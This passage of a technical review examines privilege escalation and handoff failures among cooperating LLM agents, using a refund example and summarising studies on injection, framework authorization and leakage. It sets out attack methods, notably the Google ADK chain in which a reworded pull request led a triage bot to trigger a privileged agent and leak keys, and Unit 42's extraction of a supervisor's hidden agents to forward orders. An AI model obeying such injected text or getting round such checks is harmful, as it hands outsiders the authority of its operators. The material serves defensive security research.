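The customer influenced the refund in the same way, by supplying the amount. In the basic version of this definition, an action doesn't include its argument values, so "issue a refund" is the same action at $49.50 and at $4,950. Every refund the shop pays is an escalation if customers lack permission to issue refunds, and neither of these payments is if they have it. The definition distinguishes the two payments only if permission depends on the amount, for instance if a customer may receive no more than the price of the order.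 Buckley and Schroeder de Witt allow for such rules in a separate policy layer.

Under that rule, the payment is an escalation if the order cost less than $4,950. The shop would also have to decide which payments the intake and policy agents may influence, since agents count as principals even without a payment tool.

The leftover sentence doesn't change this result. The developer originally wrote it and presumably may set refund rules, and the policy agent that copied it had already influenced the payment through its decision. The missing confirmation doesn't change the result either, unless the shop makes confirmation a condition of the permission. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt separate consent from authority, so a payment can lack a required consent without escalating privilege.

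### Cases that look alike

The definitions differ most clearly on small variations of the refund example. The table omits the amount's routine rise from tool level to user level and is based on the assumption that customers may receive only what the shop owes them.

| Case | By level | By action | By principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full run: the shop owes $49.50 and pays $4,950 without asking anyone | no | yes | yes |
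| The unit error alone: the agent understands $49.50 but enters 4950 in the tool's dollar field | no | yes | yes |
| The leftover sentence alone: the shop owes $200 and pays it without asking anyone | no | not the payment, but yes for the policy agent's unneeded message | no, unless the permission requires confirmation |
| A leftover rule that adds caution: the agent asks a human about a $30 refund | no | yes, read strictly | no |
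| A real delegation: the shop lets the policy agent decide, and pays $200 without asking anyone | no | no | no |

The unit error alone gets the same answers as the full run, although no text gained authority and no instruction went to the wrong agent. A definition that covers this error will cover almost any expensive arithmetic mistake. That breadth is acceptable when deciding whether to block a payment, since the customer isn't entitled to the money in either case, but it makes the definition much less useful for finding out what went wrong.

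If the leftover sentence is the only fault, no definition in its basic form covers the $200 payment that skipped confirmation. The action definition covers only the policy agent's unneeded message, and would cover it even if the payment agent had ignored the sentence. This is odd, because a rule with no authority over the payment agent displaced one that had it. The customer received the right amount, so the shop lost no money, but the payment skipped a human check that the shop wanted. Only the version with a separate level for each agent counts the authority that the sentence gained over the payment agent.

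Leftover text can also make an agent more careful. Suppose the policy agent's prompt includes "Ask a person before refunding a customer's second claim", and the sentence reaches the payment agent. That agent may then ask a person about a $30 refund that its own rules let it pay immediately, which takes some staff time and makes the customer wait. Under Ji and colleagues' definition, the question counts as an escalation because it is an extra tool call. That seems the wrong word for an agent that used less authority than it had. The stray rule can still do damage if it leads the agent to refuse refunds that the shop owes.

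The delegation is the hardest case to tell apart from the fault. Suppose the developer wants the policy agent to decide which refunds need confirmation. The policy agent sends the same sentence in the same notes field, and the harness gives it the same user label, but here the task requires the sentence and the payment agent should follow it. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt consider a delegation secure if it is explicit, recorded and no wider than the authority of whoever grants it. The sentence alone doesn't establish any of these conditions.

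The developer can put the grant in the payment agent's system prompt, where the model can read it. If the grant appears only in a design document, the model receives the same input in both cases. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt consider a similar situation, in which the model sees identical text in two runs, but an authorised person wrote it in one and an attacker in the other. They prove that a deterministic rule that uses only what the model sees must give the same answer both times, so it either allows an unauthorised action or blocks an authorised one.

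Their proof depends on a difference in authorship, and they conclude that the system needs a record of who wrote each text. That record wouldn't be enough for the leftover sentence, because the same developer wrote it in both cases. The system would also need a record of which agents the developer meant the sentence for.

### Does escalation need an attacker?

In ordinary security work, privilege escalation usually means gaining access that a system should have denied. Ji and colleagues give the example of a Linux user who exploits a bug to get administrator rights. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) sorts the failures of agent systems into nine classes. It uses "privilege escalation" only for an agent or tool that gains access "beyond its granted capabilities", and lists confused deputies and instruction confusion as separate classes. Under that classification, the payment agent never escalated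 its privileges, because its tool allowed payments of $4,950 from the start. The clash between two confirmation rules would be instruction confusion.

One practical reason to use the term narrowly is that a security team that hears "privilege escalation" will look for an intruder and revoke credentials, when the shop needs somebody to correct the unit of an amount and stop the policy agent from copying its rules into the notes. If the term covers every wrong amount, the number of escalations is also a poor measure of security.

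Privilege escalation can occur without any access control failing. In the standard example, Hardy's compiler overwrote the billing file using a permission it held. A definition that required a broken access control would exclude this case, even though access controls are meant to prevent exactly this kind of misused authority.

In SC Media's *After the identity fix*, the engineer Nik Kale describes a modern example. A user asks an agent to summarise a PDF, and hidden instructions in the file lead the agent to change a customer's email address and trigger a password reset. The agent's credentials are valid and properly limited, but nobody asked for either action. Kale argues that identity checks establish who is making a request, but not whether any person wanted it.

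The comparison with the refund is imperfect. Tymshare's user named the billing file, so the compiler did what the user asked, using authority the user lacked. The shop's customer asked for $49.50 and never mentioned $4,950. Hardy's case is therefore a good argument that escalation doesn't require a broken access control, but a weaker argument that an accident can count as escalation.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt offer a better argument for including accidents. Their definition depends only on which principals influenced an action and what they were allowed to do, regardless of how the influence came about. A check that compares each refund with the price of the order can stop the $4,950 payment without anyone knowing whether the cause was a missing unit or a forged email.

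An attack can also succeed without any escalation, because attackers may use authority they already have. For example, a customer who splits a valid $200 claim to avoid the shop's review receives only what the shop owes.

The level definition also misses some attacks because the text never changes level. In a smart home that Ji and colleagues describe, guests can leave messages but only the owner may open the front door. If a tool fetches a guest's message telling the agent to open the door, and the agent obeys, the text has stayed at tool level. The definitions by action and by principal both cover this case.

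The result and the cause are best described separately. The $4,950 payment is an accidental escalation if the shop's policy limits what each customer may receive. The same payment would be an escalation attack if someone had forged a record to get it. This difference affects risk estimates, because an attacker looks for the most damaging input and repeats it, while an accident depends on which refunds happen to come in. An accident can also lead to an attack without any change to the software, if a customer who receives $4,950 by mistake submits another small claim to repeat the error.

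### When having the tool counts as permission

The payment tool in the refund run checked only the amount, against a fixed limit. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, found that widely used agent software checks even less by default. The paper distinguishes capability gating, which determines which tools an agent has, from per-call authorization, which determines whether a call is allowed with its actual values.

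Mellafe Zuvic read the public code of three products at fixed versions: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payments company. All three restrict which tools an agent can use. By default, none of them checks the values in each call against a policy and blocks the call if the check fails.

LangChain looks up the tool that the model named, usually checks the format of the input, and runs the tool. Developers who want a human approval step have to add it themselves. LlamaIndex works in much the same way. Stripe's toolkit has a list of permitted actions and supports keys with restricted access. Within those limits, it passes on the amount, currency and customer that the model supplied.

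Mellafe Zuvic wrote a tool call of the kind a compromised model might produce, to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain executed the call through its normal path on a simulated payment system, and a companion test in LlamaIndex had the same result.

The audit doesn't report a vulnerability in these products, because their design leaves authorization to the developers who build with them. It also didn't cover Stripe's remote server. It shows how the products behave when a developer adds nothing, but we don't know how many deployed systems run that way.

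The audit concerns attacks, but its finding applies equally to accidents. If the software lets an agent that has a tool make any well-formed call with it, the software will also send a payout to the wrong account when the model misreads an identifier.

A companion benchmark measured how often models attempt unauthorised calls after reading an injected instruction. When the instruction presented the dangerous action as a necessary part of the user's task, 12 cheaper models attempted it in 60.3% of trials on average, and 15 flagship models in 18.9%. For some models, Mellafe Zuvic also compared this wording with a crude demand for the same action:

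| Model | Trials | Crude demand | Presented as part of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 46 | 28.3% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 70 | 0.0% | 57.1% |
| Mistral Large | 74 | 2.7% | 45.9% |

The attempts took place in a sandbox, on one author's own scenarios, so the exact rates may not carry over to real systems. The difference between the columns still matters for leftover text, because an attacker has to make an instruction look like part of the task, while a leftover rule about confirming refunds already fits a refund task. The benchmark didn't test whether models follow leftover rules as readily as an attacker's instructions.

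Checking every call wouldn't necessarily have stopped the $4,950 payment. Mellafe Zuvic's own control checks chosen values against approved lists and caps amounts. The shop's customer would be on the approved list, and $4,950 is below a $5,000 cap. To block the payment, the policy would have to include the price of the order.

MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses has an entry for software that operates with more privilege than it needs. A payment agent that can send $5,000 but usually issues $30 refunds fits that description. The excess privilege is a weakness even if no attacker has exploited it and nothing has gone wrong.

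### Where such cases fit in OWASP's list

OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of common software risks, published a list for agents on 9 December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists ten categories, coded ASI01 to ASI10. Neither schema mismatches nor leftover prompt text has its own category.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of agent failures, assigns these codes to 451 incidents and gives a short rule for each. Four of the rules are relevant to the refund:

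| Category | The registry's rule, in brief | Does the $4,950 refund fit? |
|---|---|---|
| ASI02, Tool Misuse and Exploitation | an agent uses a legitimate tool unsafely, within its privileges | yes |
| ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse | abuse of delegation, credentials or inherited privileges | doubtful |
| ASI07, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | interference with a message on its way between agents | no, the messages arrived as sent |
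| ASI08, Cascading Failures | a fault spreads beyond its origin, for instance to other agents | yes |

An incident can have several codes, so ASI02 and ASI08 can both apply. Neither requires an attacker. *OWASP ASI02* (Bhavsar, Branconier and colleagues), a guide from the software vendor Galileo, lists ambiguous instructions and unsafe delegation among the causes of tool misuse, alongside prompt injection. For ASI08, *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) gives the example of a detection agent that mistakes harmless traffic for an attack. Other agents accept the alert and shut down parts of the network.

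ASI03 is the category closest to privilege escalation. Sotiropoulos describes it as an agent inheriting more authority than it should have. In the example, a powerful GitHub access token leaks to a less privileged agent during a handoff, and an attacker gets that agent to delete a private repository or make it public. The refund pipeline leaked a sentence but no credential, so the payment agent's permissions stayed the same.

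*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) turns ASI03 into a test with three conditions, and the refund shows how much depends on their interpretation:

- The agent's reasoning contains an unverified claim to more privilege or to an exemption from confirmation. The leftover sentence meets this condition once the payment agent relies on it.
- The claim comes from forged context, poisoned memory or an invalid delegation. This holds only if an instruction that reached the wrong agent counts as an invalid delegation.
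- The agent then takes a high-privilege action outside its expected permissions. The payment broke the $100 rule but stayed within the tool's limit, so the answer depends on whether "expected permissions" include instructions.

Writers also disagree about where confused deputies belong. Kale puts them under ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack, because an attacker has redirected the agent. Sotiropoulos uses "confused deputy" for the GitHub example under ASI03, while *Clawed and Dangerous* treats it as another name for tool misuse, which is OWASP's ASI02. Anyone searching incident records for accidental handoff failures will therefore need to check several codes, and to read the descriptions because ASI02 and ASI08 cover both accidents and attacks.

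The categories don't match neatly with remedies either. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) lists typed contracts and schema validation among the countermeasures for ASI07. A typed contract that required a unit could have stopped the $4,950 refund, even though nobody tampered with a message.

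## How often do handoffs fail, and do the errors spread?

To calculate how often handoffs fail, researchers need records of complete runs, including successful ones, which lists of incidents leave out. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 runs from seven frameworks in which several agents work together on programming, mathematics or general assistance.

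### Failures in recorded runs

Six experts began by reading about 150 runs, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and noted what went wrong without a fixed list to work from. From these notes the researchers drew up MAST, a classification with 14 types of failure. Three annotators then labeled runs independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions until their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

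κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is how often two annotators agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance, so a score of 1 means full agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

The kappa of 0.88 comes from three people labeling 15 runs. OpenAI's o1 model labeled the full collection. It matched human labels 94% of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.77. Most types of failure are absent from most runs, so annotators who rarely mark anything often agree by chance. The model found 77% of the failures that people had marked, and people had not marked about one in six of the failures it reported.

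Five of the 14 types concern what passes, or should pass, between agents:

| Type of failure | Share of all failures found |
|---|---|
| An agent acts on a wrong assumption instead of asking | 6.8% |
| The system loses earlier context | 2.8% |
| The conversation restarts unexpectedly | 2.2% |
| An agent ignores another agent's input | 1.9% |
| An agent withholds something another agent needs | 0.85% |

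Together they make up about 15%. Cemri and colleagues put 32% of failures in a category called inter-agent misalignment, but that includes two problems an agent can have when working alone, which are taking actions that don't match its own reasoning (13.2%) and drifting off the task (7.4%).

The 14 percentages add up to 100, so they appear to be shares of the failures, not of the runs. They don't show how many runs contained a faulty handoff or what fraction of handoffs failed. They also depend on which systems the researchers ran, since three of the seven frameworks supplied 1,357 of the runs. Two of those three, MetaGPT and ChatDev, were run on the same programming tasks. MetaGPT had far fewer design and coordination failures than ChatDev, but 1.56 times as many failures to check the result.

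MAST has no failure type for schema mismatches or leftover prompt text. Its closest example is one of withheld information, with no attacker involved. A phone agent had the required username format but didn't send it to the supervisor agent, which didn't request it, and logins kept failing until the task failed.

Cemri and colleagues doubt that standard message formats would solve such problems, because the failures occurred between agents that shared a framework and wrote to each other in plain language. They think agents need to be better at judging what information other agents need. The username case is a poor example for that argument, because a schema for the login call could have specified the format, and the supervisor would not have had to work out what it was missing.

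The study counts a run as a failure if the system doesn't complete its task. Failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7% across systems. These rates don't measure security, because a run that completes the task but also leaks a file counts as a success. The agents ran on models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and CodeLlama, which newer models have since replaced, so the failure rates and the mix of failure types may differ today.

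### A simple model of a chain

Without a measured rate per handoff, one can still ask what a given rate would lead to. Suppose each handoff fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of at least one failure in n handoffs is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each handoff has an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is about 23% over five handoffs and 64% over twenty. At 1%, it is just under 5% over five handoffs. This is why a pipeline of fairly reliable agents can be unreliable as a whole, though some real pipelines fail more often than this calculation predicts and others less often.

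Later agents can correct an error. Let eₖ be the chance that the message is wrong after k handoffs, and let c be the chance that the next agent repairs a wrong message. Then:

eₖ₊₁ = eₖ(1 − c) + (1 − eₖ)p

If agents repair no errors, c is zero and the result is the same as before. If each agent repairs half of the errors it receives, a 5% failure rate leaves about 9% of messages wrong after five handoffs, and further handoffs barely raise that figure. The result therefore depends heavily on the repair rate, which is harder to guess than the failure rate.

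Handoff failures that share a cause are not independent. If a payment agent always reads cents as dollars, every refund goes wrong, and a developer can fix them all by correcting the unit. If one fault makes all five handoffs fail together 5% of the time, the chance of at least one failure is 5%, compared with about 23% if each handoff failed independently at the same rate.

### Four agents in a row

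Experiments can measure how often agents repair errors. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, ran a chain of four agents called Planner, Executor, Specialist and Validator. All four used GPT-4o-mini, with different system prompts and separate contexts. Wang planted unwanted content at the Planner only, including false facts, preferences such as "Always recommend Python", instructions and ways of speaking. Another model judged whether each agent's output reflected that content.

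Wang ran the chain 100 times without checks. The planted content appeared in the Planner's output in 40 runs, the Executor's in 47, the Specialist's in 72 and the Validator's in 75. The Validator evidently wasn't good at catching it.

Wang describes the rise from 40 to 75 as amplification, but the other counts are more exact. The Planner showed the content in 40 runs, and in 39 of those all four agents showed it, so the later agents repaired almost nothing.

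The rise came from runs in which the Planner's output looked clean but a later agent's showed the content. This happened in 38 of the 78 runs where at least one agent showed it. The content must have reached the later agent through a message, a tool call or the shared tool registry, even though the judge hadn't seen it in the Planner's output. A plausible reason is that a preference for Python has little effect on a plan and much more on the code. The count jumped by 25 from Executor to Specialist, which fits that explanation, but Wang didn't test it.

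Wang then repeated the experiment with a check at every boundary between agents, again with 100 runs for each kind of check:

| Check at each boundary | Shown in the final output | Shown by any agent | Shown by all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 78% | 39% |
| Comparison with clean reference outputs | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Anomaly detector with adjustable thresholds | 4% | 60% | 0% |

Both checks let the content appear somewhere in 60% of runs but stopped nearly all of it before the end of the run. The reference check's 0% is a best case, as Wang acknowledges, because it compared each output with a reference made before the content was planted. A shop using agents to handle refunds wouldn't have the right answers in advance, so the anomaly detector's 4% is the more interesting result. However, it comes from the same small set of scenarios and one old model.

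Models seem to correct some kinds of planted content and not others. In a separate test, Wang told Llama-3.1-8B false claims about the world, such as that the capital of France is Lyon, and the model rejected them in all ten trials. But when Wang planted preferences and instructions, the model was still following them after ten turns of conversation in all ten trials. A model can check a claim about France against its training, but it has nothing to check a preference against, and a leftover refund threshold is much more like a preference.

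Two Qwen models did the opposite with facts and instructions, so this isn't a general rule. They were repeating the false facts after twenty turns but never followed the planted instructions. Only preferences persisted in every model Wang tracked over time.

Wang planted all of this content deliberately, but an accidental error could spread the same way. In the paper's example, one agent in a data pipeline sets up a tool called "normalize_data" to write dates with the year first. Another agent later calls the tool by name, expecting the month first. The log records a successful call, but the second agent's analysis is wrong. The example is hypothetical, and the experiment didn't measure how often such mix-ups happen.

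### Following a marker through the pipeline

*Kill-Chain Canaries* (2026), by a different Wang, looked for where planted text stops. Each malicious instruction contained a random code, and software logged everywhere the code appeared. The study covers 950 runs, some attacked and some clean, across five models.

In the relay scenario, one agent fetched a web page containing the instruction and wrote a summary to a shared memory. A second agent read the memory and sent a report. The attacker wanted an extra report sent to an outside address. The other scenarios put the instruction in a tool result, put it in stored memory before the session began, or told the agent to raise its own privileges before taking a restricted action. With no defences switched on, the attacker succeeded this often:

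| Model | Relay between agents | Tool result | Stored memory | Raising privileges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 12 | 0 of 28 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 24 | 1 of 28 |
| GPT-5-mini | 3 of 20 | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Every model read the instruction in every attacked run. In the relay, the first agent copied the code into its summary in 19 runs, and the second agent sent the code out in all 19. The formula for independent failures describes this chain badly because the outcome depended entirely on whether the first agent copied the code.

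The two Claude models wrote summaries without the code, and Wang concludes that such a model can protect whatever agent comes after it. Some pilot evidence from mixed pairs of models suggests that a Claude model is less dependable in the second position. Developers who can afford only one strong model might then do better to put it where outside text enters, but the pilot had only three runs for each combination, which is too few to rely on for that choice.

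The software tracks only the code, so it would count a summary as clean if the summary dropped the code but kept the instruction in other words. The models may also have left the instruction out because it looked hostile, so the experiment provides little evidence about leftover text.

The privilege scenario succeeded in only 2 of 132 runs. GPT-4o-mini followed the planted instruction in all 28 runs of the other three scenarios but in none of its 28 privilege runs. So a faulty handoff doesn't necessarily lead to privilege escalation, even when the agent follows other stray instructions.

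Wang attributes the low number to the wording, which openly asked for two suspicious steps, and doesn't claim that the models resist escalation in general. That seems right, since Mellafe Zuvic found that the same action became far more likely when the instruction presented it as part of the user's task, and He and colleagues got nearly every relabelled task carried out. The 2 in 132 is a reason to count escalations separately from failures, but developers can't use it to estimate how rare escalations are.

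The attacked agents usually completed their legitimate tasks too. GPT-4o-mini did so in 90% of runs, and in a typical compromised run the agent sent one report to the supervisor and another to the attacker. A study that counts only failed tasks, as MAST does, would have missed most of these attacks.

### A bot with a collaborator's account

The clearest practical case involves the public GitHub repository for Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a software kit for building agents. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026), a report for the security company Pillar Security, describes how a low-trust agent in the repository's automation could start a high-trust one. The problem was in that automation, not in the kit itself.

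The low-trust agent sorted incoming pull requests (proposed code changes), which anyone could submit. It posted comments from an account called adk-bot, which had collaborator status. The high-trust agent started work when a collaborator or member posted a comment beginning with "@gemini-cli". The low-trust agent's account could therefore give the high-trust agent instructions, although nobody had intended this.

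Lisichkin built a copy of the setup and tried to get the first agent to post that command. At first the agent ignored the request and followed its contribution guidelines. Lisichkin then wrote a pull request that followed the guidelines and described the command as the next step in sorting the pull request. The first agent posted the command and the second agent started.

That gave Lisichkin a credential for editing other people's comments and approving changes, which was enough to fake a convincing review. Google declined to pay a reward because a maintainer would still have had to merge the malicious code, but it tightened the repository's settings and credited the finding.

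Google then added a new pair of agents with the same weakness. One analysed public bug reports and commented as adk-bot. The other wrote code to fix a bug whenever someone with sufficient rank commented "/adk-issue-fix". An outsider could write a bug report that led the first agent to post this command. The Hacker News' *Google Deletes 3 ADK AI Workflows After Malicious GitHub Issue* (2026) reports that the second agent's trigger checked which account posted the command, but not whether an outsider had manipulated that account.

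The second agent's filter allowed only commands beginning with "git" or "gh". But git can launch other programs, and the filter didn't cover writing files, so Lisichkin could run any code on the machine and read the bot's access token, a Google API key and a cloud service key.

Both agents in this handoff followed their rules. The first was allowed to comment on bug reports, and the second was right to obey a collaborator. But the second agent treated the first's comment as an order, which gave a stranger's text a collaborator's authority. This would be an escalation by level, and also by principal, because the stranger influenced an action that only trusted people could request.

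Lisichkin calls it the first practical case of one agent being used to attack another in a real production system. The vulnerable automation was real, and another researcher had already made the sorting agent print a harmless test phrase on the live repository. But Lisichkin ran the first full attack chain in a copy of the repository, and The Hacker News reports that the proof-of-concept attacks don't show that criminals exploited the flaw or that anyone tampered with a published version of ADK. It isn't publicly known whether the stolen token could have changed the main code. Google deleted three of the workflows in a patch dated 9 June 2026.

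ADK itself had a separate flaw that is easy to confuse with this one. OSV's *CVE-2026-18236* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes how an attacker who could insert events into a session's history could forge the confirmation for a tool call and make the agent run an unauthorised tool. The software treated an entry in the history as proof that someone had agreed, as a payment agent might if it read "confirmed" in a copied conversation.

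### A supervisor that passes orders on

In *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents*, Unit 42 attacked a sample energy-management application built on Amazon Bedrock. A supervisor agent in the application passed requests to three specialist agents. The attacker was an ordinary user with access to the chat window. Bedrock's guardrails and its pre-processing step, which screens requests before they reach the agents, were off.

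The researchers first found out how the application routed requests, then got the supervisor to describe the specialist agents. The supervisor had standing instructions not to reveal its tools or the other agents. It didn't give the agents' exact names, but it described their jobs well enough to identify them. The researchers could then address one specialist by its job and tell the supervisor to forward their message word for word.

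The solar panel agent paraphrased its own instructions, and another specialist listed its tools with each one's inputs and outputs. Neither disclosure did any damage directly. In the last test, the researchers used what they had learned to get the solar panel agent to open a support ticket asking for a refund and free credits. The agent was supposed to open tickets only for solar panel problems it couldn't solve, but the tool's log shows that it used the researchers' text word for word.

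The supervisor is the weak point in the last test because it forwarded the attacker's order to the specialist, which acted on it. The attacker could not use the ticket tool directly. If another system paid refunds from tickets without checking them, the false ticket would trigger a payment. The sample application had no such system, so nobody received any money.

Bedrock's built-in guardrail against prompt attacks stopped all of these attacks when Unit 42 turned it on, and the group found no vulnerability in Bedrock itself. The result therefore applies to applications whose developers leave the guardrail off, and it is unknown how many do.

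### Are there accidents on record?

The Google and Bedrock cases are demonstrations by security researchers, and neither documents harm to anyone in normal use. Both required someone to write a malicious message. None of the studies described here documents an accidental privilege escalation between agents in a deployed system.

Accidental handoff failures without privilege escalation are well documented in test runs. In one, the phone agent didn't pass on the username format, and the benchmark task failed. A failure like the Google one could also happen by accident. If the agent that analysed bug reports had ended a comment with the command for requesting a fix, as advice to the maintainers, it might have started the fix itself. Neither Lisichkin nor The Hacker News reports that this happened.

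The lack of recorded accidents is weak evidence that they are rare. Security companies look for attacks and publish what they find, while a shop that overpays a refund has little reason to tell anyone and may not notice.

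## How far do labels, filters and narrower prompts help?

A shop that doesn't know how often its handoffs fail can still change what the payment agent reads. It can label each message with its source, leave out text the agent doesn't need, and filter the rest. It can also choose a model that ranks sources more reliably. With all four measures, the payment agent's model still decides whether to pay.

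### Source labels

The simplest label is the sender's name in front of each message. Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, tested this against a malicious prompt that copies itself from agent to agent. In their pipelines, the first agent read an email, a PDF or a web page, and later agents did jobs such as summarising and editing. The agents ran on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo. The harness put the agent's name in square brackets in front of each reply before passing it on.

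On its own, the tag reduced the attack's success rate by only 5%. Injections also work on models that know they are reading an email, so knowing the source is evidently not enough. The tag did much better together with older defences:

| Defence | What it adds | Attacks that succeed without the tag | With the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking | a special symbol that sets agents' text apart from the user's | 76% | 0% |
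| Instruction defence | an order never to modify the user's instructions | at least 76% | 3% |
| Sandwich | the user's instructions, repeated around the agent's reply | nearly all | 16% |

This may be because the tag identifies the speaker and the other defence leads the model to take that into account. The 0% needs some caution. Marking alone also stopped every attack until Lee and Tiwari found a way to neutralise the symbol. They wrote their attacks by hand and warn that automatically generated ones may get past the tag. The models are also long out of date.

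Leftover rules are harder to handle with tags, because even a correct tag can fail to help. The tag in "Policy agent: Amounts under 5000 need no confirmation" names the right sender, but deciding on confirmations is the policy agent's job, so the name might make the rule more convincing. A label such as "written for the policy agent only" would be more useful, but the harness can add it only if somebody has recorded who the rule was for.

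Zhang and colleagues have since tested how well much newer models use written labels. Their benchmark has 853 tasks in which instructions carry numbered privilege tags, and the model must follow the higher-ranking instruction in each conflict. Half the tasks are programming problems with 12 style rules each, such as whether to indent by two spaces or four. None of the conflicts is an attack, and every tag is correct. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of the tasks, GPT-5.4 passed 39.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 33.2%.

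These scores make the models look worse at ranking than they are. A programming task has about six winning rules, and breaking one fails the whole task. GPT-5.4 passed 60.9% of the programming tasks at high reasoning effort. If its errors were independent, it would have followed each winning rule about 92% of the time. The payment agent has only two rules to compare, and newer models may do better.

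The benchmark's results on wording are more worrying for a developer who relies on tags. Zhang and colleagues replaced a scale on which 1 ranks highest with one on which larger numbers rank higher. On the programming tasks, this lowered GPT-5.4's score by 8.4 percentage points and Opus 4.6's by 8.0, but raised one Qwen model's by 5.9. When they changed the numbers slightly but kept their order, at least 8% of the outcomes flipped between pass and fail for five of six models, although some of those flips may be ordinary variation between runs.

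A label gives no guarantee if a model has to interpret it, because the model must detect the label, connect it to a rule about authority and recognize that the rule applies to the sentence it is reading. Ye and colleagues found that a model may instead rely on how the sentence sounds. The payment tool rejects a refund of $5,001 every time, but a model that handles a misleading sentence correctly 99% of the time will still get about ten in a thousand such refunds wrong.

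Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker could also forge a written label by tagging a malicious instruction with a high privilege. A harness can reduce that risk by stripping anything that looks like a tag from incoming text before it adds its own, but the model still has to act on the harness's labels.

### Building the receiver's prompt afresh

Leaving text out of a model's prompt prevents the model from misjudging it. The blog post on tianpan.co recommends that the parent agent declare the subagent's role, inputs, tools and data, and that the harness build a new prompt from that declaration. It advises against the shortcut of copying the parent's prompt and trimming it for the subagent.

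When a developer creates a subagent's prompt by copying and trimming an existing one, a line they forget to remove may go unnoticed for months. If they write the prompt from scratch and forget to include a line, the subagent is more likely to fail at its task or ask a question.

How much work this takes depends on the framework. According to the post, agents in an AutoGen group chat share the conversation history by default, and CrewAI passes each task's output along the sequence. In Google's ADK, a setting on the receiving agent controls how much of the history that agent gets.

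The post's claim that construction from scratch "leaves nothing" behind is too strong. It holds for text the harness would otherwise have copied, but a model writing the new prompt can include something that belongs elsewhere, as the models in *PerspectiveGap* often did. A clean system prompt also doesn't affect messages that arrive later, including the notes field in a refund record. The post reports no measurements of how well its method works.

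### Passing only what the role needs

Lee and Tiwari found that the self-copying attack succeeded about 20% less often when each agent in a pipeline saw only part of the message history instead of all of it. An agent that sees the full history can pick up the malicious prompt even if the agent before it ignored it. With partial histories, the prompt stops spreading when one agent doesn't repeat it. The attack kept most of its success rate because a prompt that each agent repeats can spread without a shared history.

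Filters and narrower prompts may also remove information the receiver needs. The subagents that He and colleagues attacked started without the main agent's knowledge of what a program did, which probably made them easier to mislead. Missing context can also cause errors without an attacker. If the payment agent never sees the customer's email, it can't act on a stray "please treat as urgent", but it also can't see that the customer wrote "$49.50", which might have been its best clue that 4950 meant cents.

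A developer can often keep the clue without passing on the rest of the email. The intake agent could copy the customer's own figure into a separate field, and a validator could restrict that field to a currency sign and a number. The payment agent could then compare two versions of the amount, neither of which has room for an instruction. This works only for facts that someone knew would matter, so it would miss an unforeseen condition such as "refund only if the parcel is still missing on Friday".

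None of the studies described here compares fresh prompts with trimmed ones on the same tasks, or measures how much useful context agents lose. Developers have good reasons to narrow a handoff, but they have to test whether the agent can still do its job.

### Leakage in eight frameworks

The evidence is better on how far confidential values travel between agents in normal use. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) uses 485 scenarios from AgentLeak, a public benchmark: 147 legal, 138 corporate, 100 financial and 100 medical. Each scenario has at least two agents with different roles, a store of confidential fields and a policy on who may receive which field.

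The researchers chose one forbidden value in each scenario and ran the scenario twice, changing only that value. They used the same prompts, tools and model (Qwen3-32B) in eight frameworks, for a total of 7,760 runs. A detector then searched for the value in seven places: the final answer, messages between agents, tool inputs, tool results, shared memory, logs and output files. It checked for exact matches and familiar formats first, and a second model judged paraphrases.

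The table excludes disclosures that the policy allowed. The last column shows how often the values that could be checked were correct:

| Framework | Leakage | Correct values |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | 43.38% | 87.15% |
| LangChain | 25.50% | 25.59% |
| LangGraph | 23.71% | 26.40% |
| CrewAI | 21.01% | 27.75% |
| Semantic Kernel | 0.67% | 67.11% |
| LlamaIndex | 0.50% | 36.23% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 0.48% | 42.55% |
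| Google ADK | 0.29% | 47.06% |

The highest rate is about 150 times the lowest. Ogundoyin and Ikram repeated the comparison at three other temperature settings, which control how much a model's output varies, and no framework's rate moved by more than 0.41 points. So the gap between the upper and lower four is reliable for this model and these scenarios, but the lower four are effectively tied.

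The percentages appear to be shares of recorded events, such as messages or tool calls, rather than runs. Every framework had the same number of runs, so an overall rate per run would be the plain average of the column, 14.4%, but the paper gives 21.44%. Excluding authorised disclosures lowered that figure by only 0.19 points, as expected, since the researchers had picked values that the scenarios mostly forbid agents to share.

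A system can have a low leak rate and still hand off bad data. LlamaIndex rarely leaked, but only 36.23% of its checkable values were correct. A garbled phone number protects someone's privacy but gives the next agent the wrong number.

Most of the leaks were in tool inputs and results, and far fewer were in the answers to users. A developer who reads only those answers will miss most of the leaks.

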